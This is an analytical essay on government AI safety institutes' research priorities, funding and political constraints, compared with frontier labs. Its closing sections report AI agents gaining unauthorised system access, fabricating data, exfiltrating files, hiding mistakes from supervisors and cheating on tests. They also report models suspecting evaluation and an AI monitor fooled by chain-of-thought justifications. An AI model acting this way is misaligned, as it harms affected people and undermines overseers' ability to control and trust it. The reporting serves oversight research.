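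UK AISI had been a funder for some time. In April 2025, it chose 20 projects for its first grant scheme, on society's resilience to AI. The total workload is also manageable. If two people spent two hours each on every one of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project, the first review would have taken 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of one person's time, at an institute with more than 100 technical staff. If each of the 60 projects then needed half a day of advice a month, that would occupy about one and a half full-time staff.

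But most of that work falls on the few people who understand alignment theory, some of whom have left, so Cavanaugh and Camilleri's concern is reasonable. Their concern is about which public body should run the grants, though, and the public-goods argument applies equally to any of them. UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, which mainly give grants, already contribute to the Alignment Project. They could handle the applications and contracts while UK AISI's specialists chose the problems and judged the best proposals.

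### Alternatives to grants

A government can also change what research is worth to a lab, or what it costs, instead of paying for it directly.

*Liability* makes companies pay for harm they cause. Suppose the honesty project's £40 million benefit to everyone else consists of prevented harm, for which each of the five labs would otherwise pay £8 million in damages. The project is now worth £12 million to each lab, more than it costs, and no official has to choose the topic. But each lab would still prefer a rival to pay. Courts may struggle to determine which system caused a harm, and a company worth £100 billion can't pay for a £1 trillion disaster. Liability can also discourage research, because a company that studies its model's faults creates evidence that victims could use against it.

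Required testing gives a lab a reason to do whatever research will get its model approved. It works best where a good test already exists. Where the test is poor, the lab has a reason to raise its score without improving its model. Required testing also needs a law, and UK AISI has no power to make companies hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

*Prizes* let a government pay only for success, without guessing who will achieve it. UK AISI offered a bounty in November 2024 for new tests of dangerous abilities. Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or breaking a safeguard. But in alignment, much of the difficulty is stating the problem properly. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Nobody can offer a prize for a solution until someone has done that work. Prizes also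 don't support researchers financially before they win.

*Shared computing power* lowers the cost of research. If free computing cut the honesty project's cost from £10 million to £3 million, a single lab that gained £4 million from the project would find it worth doing, and a university might manage it too. Companies already offer some free computing. The AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits are most useful to people who run large experiments. A mathematician working on debate needs a salary more than computing power, so a grant is still hard to replace for that kind of research.

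## Limited state technical capacity as an explanation

Governments may do less alignment research because they lack the people, computing power and access to models that much of it requires. If so, we would expect institutes with more of these resources to do more alignment research, and an institute that gets more money to spend some of it on alignment.

### What alignment research needs

Evaluators can do a lot through an API, without the model's weights, and a simple test may take only days.

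A researcher who wants to build an activation probe needs the model's weights, because an API normally returns only the model's output. Testing a new method for training honest models also requires training models with it. If a team compares four versions of the method with ordinary training, and trains five models each way because results vary by chance, it needs 25 training runs. At £20,000 each, these would cost £500,000, which is under 1% of UK AISI's annual budget but nearly 7% of CAISSI's. The team would also need people who know how to train language models, whom the labs pay very well, and perhaps months to work out why the early attempts failed.

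Theory, interpretability research on models with public weights, and control experiments on an imitation of a lab's systems cost less. They still take time and skilled people, but they don't require a frontier lab's computers.

UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute had found that AI agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. An institute could therefore spend a large budget increase on longer tests and do no more alignment research than before.

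### What the institutes have

The table compares the two institutes with the most detailed public figures.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Probably about 30 |
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $89 million) | $10 million |
| Extra money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | About $5 million a year from a loan, until September 2026 |
| Top of the usual pay range | £145,000 (about $195,000) | About $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale |
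| Access to models | Leading models before release, and some labs' monitoring systems | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |

The American staff figure is a rough estimate because CAISSI describes its teams as small without giving numbers. Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff in 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. ABC News has since reported departures from the centre.

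ABC News put UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The estimates differ because Transformer included $10 million that CAISSI had borrowed from a federal technology fund for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Britain's extra £120 million ($161 million, as converted by the Hürriyet Daily News) equals sixteen years of CAISSI's regular funding.

Smaller institutes have less funding. Canada's C$50 million over five years comes to C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISSI gets because a Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one. In 2022, Singapore gave $37 million to set up the research centre that later became its safety institute. Araujo and colleagues could not establish how much funding it received after that.

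The AI Security Institute also has priority access to computing power in Britain's national research facilities, which is worth over £1.5 billion. This access should make training experiments much easier. In the United States, IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated what it would cost CAISI to carry out its assignments in full. IFP's figures imply a computing budget of a little under $6 million a year.

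These budgets are hard to compare with the labs' because the labs' 2025 research agendas included no spending figures. But OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which is three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

The pay gap is clearer. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's top rate. Lower pay therefore makes recruitment harder but not impossible.

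### How institutes build capacity

UK AISI can pay what it does by working around the normal civil service pay scale. The AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists a top salary made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 "technical allowance". The role is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The institute also considers applicants of any nationality for some roles and takes people on temporary loan from other employers.

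The American centre has stricter rules. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* says employees must be US citizens, and on 30 September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring. A bill in the House of Representatives would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire such experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary.

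IFP suggests other ways to work around the shortage. NIST could use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers above the ordinary pay scale, and other agencies could lend staff or buy evaluations from the centre. The centre can also take guest researchers. It can work with non-profits, as NIST explained in December 2025, and have companies build tests, as Scale AI did with DualChem.

Shared software lets a small institute test a model without first building the tools itself. In April 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, chooses a model and any tools it may use, and specifies how to mark the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records the results. The institute added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and released more of its engineering tools in June 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri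 report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools. Training a model still requires a team that knows how to do it, so Inspect may have made evaluation even more attractive to governments with little technical capacity.

AI systems can also do some of the work. The Control Red Team uses language models heavily to automate its attacks and analysis. This may make a staff shortage matter less, but computing power and access to good models will then matter more.

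### Why voluntary access favours short tests

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and UK AISI has similar arrangements with several labs. A British minister said UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

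A company has good reasons to let a government briefly test a model before release. The testers may find a fault in time for the company to fix it, and the company can tell customers that a government has examined the model. A two-year study offers the company less. The researchers might need the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets, and they might publish embarrassing findings after the company has stopped selling the model.

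Researchers also have to plan for losing access. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that the company withdraws it. A two-week test will almost certainly finish, but a two-year project has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of finishing. A cautious manager may therefore choose the test even if the longer project would be more valuable. Access can also end for political reasons, as when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026.

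The access companies give suits misuse research better than alignment research. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such models help testers find out what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. Alignment researchers would often prefer to know how training produced a model's usual behaviour. The Star reports that companies don't tell UK AISI's researchers how they train their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if a company explains its safety measures but keeps its training methods secret.

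Goodwill does support some longer research. The Control Red Team attacks monitoring systems from labs including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of its research questions is how to estimate the share of dangerous actions a monitor would catch, including kinds nobody has seen yet. The labs rely on these monitors, so they benefit from knowing the answer.

### Do better-resourced institutes do more alignment research?

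Britain and the United States fit the prediction. UK AISI has programmes on alignment and control. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it was recruiting for a Model Transparency team in the advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. CAISI's six teams cover agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, measurement in real settings, assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. Their listed activity closest to alignment is the agent security team's work on reward hacking, which the team treats as a security risk.

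UK AISI's history also fits this explanation. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, and its first technical results covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, as well as safeguards. That August, it said it planned to study safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It had control and alignment programmes by May 2025, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. But AI models also became much more capable over the same period, which might have drawn the institute towards alignment even if it hadn't grown.

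The capacity explanation fits the smaller institutes less well. Canada's institute has less money than CAISSI, yet it was a founding partner of the Alignment Project, and academics propose the questions for one of the institute's two research streams. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million, but when it sought technical help in 2025, it mostly asked for ways to assess risks because it has a law to enforce. Canada's example also suggests a general problem with the capacity explanation, since a government that lacks researchers can still pay for other people's research.

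### Would more money change the agenda?

In the United States, most of the proposed extra money would go to more testing. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give the centre $27 million, IFP reports. The $16 million increase would fund rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad.

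IFP itself wants the centre to have $84 million a year. Its estimate divides $52 million of this among four kinds of work:

| Work | Annual cost | Share of $52 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government, including research with DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness | $3.5 million | 7% |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 47% |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 26% |
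| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 20% |

The rest would pay for computing, contractors, support staff and similar costs. IFP thinks a centre with $26 million could not afford to work with DARPA, whereas one with $84 million could contribute a small team. More money would therefore add some research related to alignment, but testing and standards would still dominate, partly because IFP costed the assignments the administration had already given the centre.

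The shortage of money is also partly a choice. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in the previous budget, including $55 million for AI research and measurement science, $10 million of it for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. The full $84 million would take about 11% of that flexible money. Even the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, and the sponsor of an amendment to raise this to $100 million withdrew it.

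### Academics and cheap alignment research

Academics are short of computing power too, yet many of them study interpretability. Obernolte worries that advanced AI research might soon happen only "behind closed doors by large companies". The National Science Foundation is setting up a centre to help researchers get computing power and other resources (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). In the meantime, government researchers could use smaller models and public weights, as academics do, although ministers usually want to know about the newest models.

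Limited capacity also doesn't easily explain UK AISI's priorities. It is the best-funded institute and has enough money to do more alignment research, yet most of its programmes cover risks and measurement. Its staff may be divided differently from its programmes, but a lack of money for alignment research is clearly not why it does so much testing.

None of the six teams on CAISSI's careers page in September 2026 was an alignment team. The seventeen assignments from the administration explain this better than limited capacity does, because CAISSI could afford cheap alignment research such as theory. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so two theorists would cost $700,000, or 7% of the centre's regular budget. Finding them would be difficult, but the centre already had a leading specialist in Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI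 and was the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer.

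## Political constraints as an explanation

Politicians and senior officials chose CAISSI's assignments, and the centre's small budget doesn't explain why those include so little alignment research. They have also changed the centre's name, its leaders and what it can publish. British ministers renamed their institute too. If political pressure explains why governments do less alignment research than labs, government alignment research should have shrunk after these interventions, or at least grown more slowly than other government work.

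### How politicians can change a research agenda

A minister can stop a research project at a government institute without knowing it exists. Suppose a researcher there wants to spend two years studying why AI agents lie about their work. The institute's mandate might cover only criminals and hostile states. If the institute is renamed, staff might be discouraged from proposing work that sounds like the old name. The government might give the money to another team, or give the institute so many urgent tasks that nobody has time to study honesty. A new director might have other interests. Even if the researcher finishes the study, officials might not let the institute publish it.

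A ban on publication takes effect in a day, while a new mandate changes research slowly because the staff still have the same skills and interests. Research also continues under a publication ban, so outsiders may think a topic is being neglected when the results are just not being published.

### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

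That was mostly true. The institute kept testing models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and its work on misaligned AI grew. It published its alignment agenda and launched the Alignment Project within six months of the renaming. The government helped the institute raise money for alignment research, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted that research to stop.

Bias was the exception, and none of the eleven programmes in the 2025 agenda covers it. So the renaming may have moved the institute further from academics who study AI ethics without moving it much further from the labs.

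### The American renaming and the new tasks

The American centre faced political pressure before it was renamed. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) covered reports of planned layoffs at NIST. Jason Green-Lowe, then director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the cuts would severely damage the government's capacity to study AI safety and that the savings would be "trivial".

Explaining the new name that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He promised that the renamed centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. His complaint about regulation was odd because the centre had never had regulatory power.

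In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said NIST should turn from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements, and should standardise evaluations later, according to MeriTalk. That order has a reasonable technical basis, since a test result means little until people agree on how to measure. But the AI Action Plan, released the same month, gave the centre seventeen tasks that included evaluating national-security risks, so the centre never stopped evaluating risks.

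NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026 that the plan names NIST as a whole in more than 25 actions. Some are ordinary technical jobs, such as writing standards for secure data centres, but others are openly political. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The plan also calls for testing Chinese models for "alignment" with Chinese Communist Party talking points, meaning whether they repeat the party's views.

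The same presentation lists five focus areas for the centre:

- adoption of AI in the US economy;
- adoption of American AI abroad;
- competition with China;
- secure use of American AI;
- protection of American AI from adversaries.

None of them mentions AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, although the presentation later describes the centre's research on agents that cheat in tests.

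The choice of director could have changed this. In early 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and then worked at Anthropic. Before Burns had finished the hiring process, the department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. It praised Fall's scientific leadership but explained the change only by saying it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. The timing makes a political motive plausible, but Mitchell quotes nobody who confirms one.

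Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. A centre with three leaders or intended leaders in one year will struggle to plan a two-year research project, whatever those leaders think about alignment.

### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, as Budd noted in his letter to the White House.

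A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details, which came from unnamed sources. The officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

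Security is a good reason to withhold some findings. A report that identifies the best model for hacking could help hackers choose one. But the centre could leave out dangerous details, or wait until the developer had fixed the fault. Security is a weaker reason to withhold a finding that a model often ignores its instructions, which customers would want to know. Budd supported the NSA's role but still asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He pointed out that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them.

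NIST still published its draft guidance on uplift studies in November, so outsiders could learn how the centre thought people should test AI, but not what the centre had found in its own tests of frontier models.

The testing framework has also remained secret. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Political decisions can also cause staff shortages. The Brennan Center reports that the administration cut CISA's workforce by a third before giving it a share of this work.

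### The request about British testers

In September 2026, American politics affected British research too. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to expand access as quickly as possible.

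A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A government can reasonably want to repair its own computers first, but British hospitals and banks also need time for repairs. If the American review took the full 30 days before a release, UK AISI would get the model no earlier than the public.

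The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had held back its model before the first report.

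The request came from Cairncross's office, but the American centre had listed UK AISI as a partner in March. The two groups of researchers could have worked well together and still lost the ability to test the same model, because neither controlled access to it.

A ban like this would most hurt tests of new models' cyber and weapons abilities, which are mainly useful for finding dangers before release. It would barely affect theoretical work on debate. If the White House had kept the ban in place, UK AISI might have had a reason to move staff *towards* alignment.

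### Who the American centre answers to

On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said the White House arrangement was informal. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. According to both reports, control was moving towards the White House, but neither shows how much of the centre's daily work had changed.

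Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Defenders of the move said it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a director who sees the president's advisers every week may find it easier to ask them for another $10 million but harder to tell them that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

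Formal protection against interference had meanwhile weakened. On 19 August, the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The new version also drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names NIST among the agencies at risk. Both letters are mainly about census and economic figures, and neither accuses officials of changing a finding about AI. The old policy was in force in June, when officials halted the centre's reports, so keeping it might not have made much difference.

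### Did the research change, or only the words?

If the renamings changed the substance of the work, some projects should have ended and new ones that nobody would have chosen before should have started. Otherwise, the old projects should have continued under new labels.

| Body and topic | Before its renaming in 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: misuse | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities | The same, plus a team on criminal misuse |
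| UK AISI: misaligned AI | A plan to study safety cases for more advanced models | Programmes on alignment and control, and a grant fund |
| US centre: weapons and cyber risks | A taskforce with other federal agencies | The same taskforce, with more members |
| US centre: attacks on AI agents | First experiments, published in January 2025 | A system that searches for stronger attacks |
| US centre: reports on frontier models | Public | Public until June 2026, then halted |

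The taskforce is the clearest case of continuity, which Lutnick's speech did not suggest. The centre still had its original name when it created the taskforce to test AI models for national-security risks, and the taskforce has continued to grow under the centre's later names, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The centre even kept its interest in misaligned AI after dropping the word "safety". In its 2026 request for information about AI agents, it listed misaligned objectives as a security risk but told people not to send comments on criminals using agents for cyberattacks, MeriTalk reports.

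The American calls for research on interpretability and control are harder to explain by political hostility to alignment. The administration put them in the AI Action Plan a month after it renamed the centre, and AI Forge turned them into research challenges that include misaligned goals. Officials seem to have objected more to the label "safety", and to the regulation they associated with it, than to the technical problem.

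The new label still favoured research on failures that would concern a military operator. Work on the subject also moved mainly to DARPA and the National Science Foundation, so looking only at the centre would give the false impression that the US government had almost abandoned it.

Political direction changed the substance of some government work. The administration's priorities led to the review of Chinese models' political views and the deletions from the risk framework, and the halt to public reports left other researchers without information they could have used. Britain dropped bias as a priority. None of these changes explains much of the gap in alignment research.

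The dates are another problem for the political explanation. Government institutes were already concentrating on testing in 2024, before either renaming and before Trump returned to office. The Biden administration had put the American centre inside a measurement agency, which was also a political decision but didn't require hostility to alignment.

Comparing an institute's work before and after it was renamed can't establish how much politics mattered, because AI was also becoming more capable. UK AISI might have built an even larger alignment team if ministers had kept the old name. American policy also changed. Officials had wanted less attention to risk in 2025, but by May 2026 they wanted to know what the models could do, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described new testing agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier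 approach.

### The case for and against political direction

Researchers who spend public money shouldn't have complete freedom to choose their topics. Voters elected the government, and a minister can fairly decide that fraud matters more this year than a theorem about debate. Scientists have their own fashions and may prefer problems that interest their colleagues. Voters can remove ministers who choose badly, but they can't remove a laboratory's research director.

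According to this argument, politicians can help choose what an institute studies, but they shouldn't influence its findings. A minister can reasonably ask an institute to compare American and Chinese models, but the comparison would be worthless if the minister also told it which should win.

Control over publication can have a similar effect, even if every published figure is correct. Suppose attackers can hijack a Chinese model in 40% of attempts and an American one in 35%. If officials allow the institute to publish only the first figure, a company may switch to the American model expecting to be much safer, when the switch would reduce the attackers' success rate by only an eighth.

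Political direction is also hard to justify as democratic if the legislature can't find out about it. In October 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Lofgren opposes the administration, but Budd, a Republican, also had to write a letter asking for publication to continue.

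Under a better arrangement, ministers would set an institute's broad priorities in public, and its scientists would choose the methods and publish the results. Officials could still withhold dangerous details, but they would have to record what they withheld and why, and let a legislative committee with security clearance check their reasons. A government could still neglect alignment, but voters would be able to see that it had chosen to do so.

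### Political and commercial pressure on labs

Labs also face political pressure. In May 2026, company sources said that labs were cooperating with the White House, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that they saw this as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". By July, the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed other labs the possible consequences of disagreeing with the government.

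These pressures mostly affected who could use or test a model. There is little sign that they changed which alignment problems labs studied, though a company that depends on officials' goodwill may hesitate to publish research that embarrasses them.

Commercial pressure affects the choice of topics more directly. A manager doesn't need a new mandate to move researchers from a theory of honesty to a fault that is annoying customers. Labs can also keep results private for business reasons. A senator could at least demand an explanation when officials halted the American centre's reports, but Google DeepMind has no obligation to explain why its recent experiments on debate remain unpublished.

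## Whether government and lab priorities converged between 2024 and 2026

By late 2026 governments and labs had more research problems in common than in 2024 and often studied them in the same way, but their reasons for studying them had changed less.

Organizations can share a research topic without sharing a method, or share both and still have different reasons for the work. Suppose a household assistant starts paying bills without asking. If the family's bank and the assistant's developer both investigate, they share a topic, and if both replay the payments in a simulated account, they also share a method. But the bank may only want to know whether to keep the assistant out of its customers' accounts, while the developer wants to train the next version differently.

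Growth in a government institute's staff can also look like convergence with the labs, even if its priorities have barely changed. UK AISI has roughly tripled in size since May 2024. If 5 of its 30 researchers had worked on alignment then and 20 of 100 did so now, the number of alignment researchers would have quadrupled, but their share would have risen only from 17% to 20%. The institute doesn't publish researcher numbers by area, so the comparison has to rest mostly on what each body published.

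### Priorities in 2024

Government and lab priorities were never completely separate. The Star traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute's founding document listed loss of control among the risks it would test for. But most of the institute's early results were about misuse, as was the American institute's draft guidance for developers in July 2024.

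| Topic | UK institute, 2024 | US institute, 2024 | Labs, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and attacks on safeguards | Draft guidance on managing misuse, and a national-security taskforce | Mostly under safety frameworks |
| Measurement | Inspect and a set of ready-made evaluations | A central task, as part of NIST | 11% of safety papers |
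| Alignment | A plan to study safety cases for more advanced models | Little published | Human feedback and interpretability, 62.5% of safety papers |
| Control and monitoring | Tests of what AI agents could do | Early experiments on attacks against agents | No control papers in the count |

### Priorities in late 2026

| Topic | UK AISI | US centre | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Similar tests, plus work on crime | Teams on cyber, chemistry and biology | Classifiers and activation probes that guard products |
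| Measurement | International guidance on evaluation | Draft guidance on benchmarks and uplift, and work on agent standards | Experimental checks of alignment, and measures of automated research |
| Alignment | Grants, and investigations of misaligned behaviour | Research on agents that cheat in tests | Still a main subject, with plans to automate it |
| Control and monitoring | Attacks on labs' monitoring systems, and guides to monitoring | Automated searches for stronger attacks on agents | Monitoring of models' reasoning, scans of old transcripts, and incident reports |

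Britain changed most on alignment and control, and the labs changed most on measurement and monitoring. The American centre changed least.

### Britain's move towards alignment

Kyle, the minister who took "safety" out of the British institute's name, wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* in 2025 that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute already had alignment and control programmes by May that year, and the Alignment Project followed in July.

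In 2026 the AI Security Institute published much more about whether people can oversee AI at all. *Loss of Oversight*, a report released in May, warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could stop working well as AI develops. On 2 December the institute published a guide for non-specialists, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), which defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

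Two days earlier, the AI Security Institute had published a similar guide to the use of AI in AI research, *how AI is being used to build AI*. The guide uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which AI systems develop their successors without human intervention. The institute worries that faster research would lead sooner to models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is a long-standing concern about misuse. It also worries that faster research could leave people too little time to measure new abilities and test protections, and that each generation of AI would have more influence over the next. The institute is unsure how far or how fast this automation will go, and it discusses what evidence governments and the public would need to keep track of it.

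The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, were blunter in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain".

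*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the letter. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there was no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute's alignment team had said something similar in 2025, but about AI that matches people at most intellectual work, whereas the directors' statement covers the models people use today.

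They also reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of them. When it could also read the chain of thought, it missed them in 51%. Perhaps a written justification can persuade an AI reviewer that a bad action was reasonable. The result is awkward for labs that hope to have AI systems monitor each other's reasoning.

In 85% of runs, the same model suspected that it was being tested. At that rate, only about 45 of 300 runs would be free of suspicion. Even if all 45 were harmless, evaluators could be 95% confident only that the rate of harm in unsuspecting runs was below about 6%. If all 300 runs had counted, that limit would have been 1%. Suspicion doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but evaluators can't assume that it makes no difference.

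Burnham responded with four "guardrails" for other governments to agree on. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), one is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to how a lab might describe alignment and control, but ministers have changed their spending more slowly than their language. The £500 million from the Budget mentioned in the same announcement is for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

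Other leaders used similar language in September, when heads of state issued a joint statement called *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In response, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Calls like these show that loss of control has become a political concern, but they don't come with research funding.

### The labs' move towards monitoring and incident reports

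Labs tested their models long before 2026, but after that summer's incidents they began to publish much more about what had gone wrong.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes how it had searched for more. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. It missed some transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, and the fourth incident was in those transcripts.

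Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. If the cases are independent, we can say with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, and it relied on one of its own models as the reviewer.

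OpenAI went further on 16 September by introducing a standing framework for reporting misalignment. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes the six incidents OpenAI disclosed with it, in which AI agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid mistakes from the people supervising them. All the incidents had happened in the previous six months and involved systems still in development. Hospitals and airlines have reported near misses for decades, so OpenAI was borrowing a method from public safety to study alignment.

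Labs also started to publish measurements that governments want. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the amount of AI research that AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If it does, outsiders could check some of the evidence that UK AISI says is missing.

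The labs' work on misuse is harder to date because much of it is internal. Google DeepMind's July account of the probes that guard Gemini is one sign of this work. Anthropic's stated priorities also shifted. By October, its roadmap had goals with target dates for safeguards and monitoring, while its alignment goal was under review.

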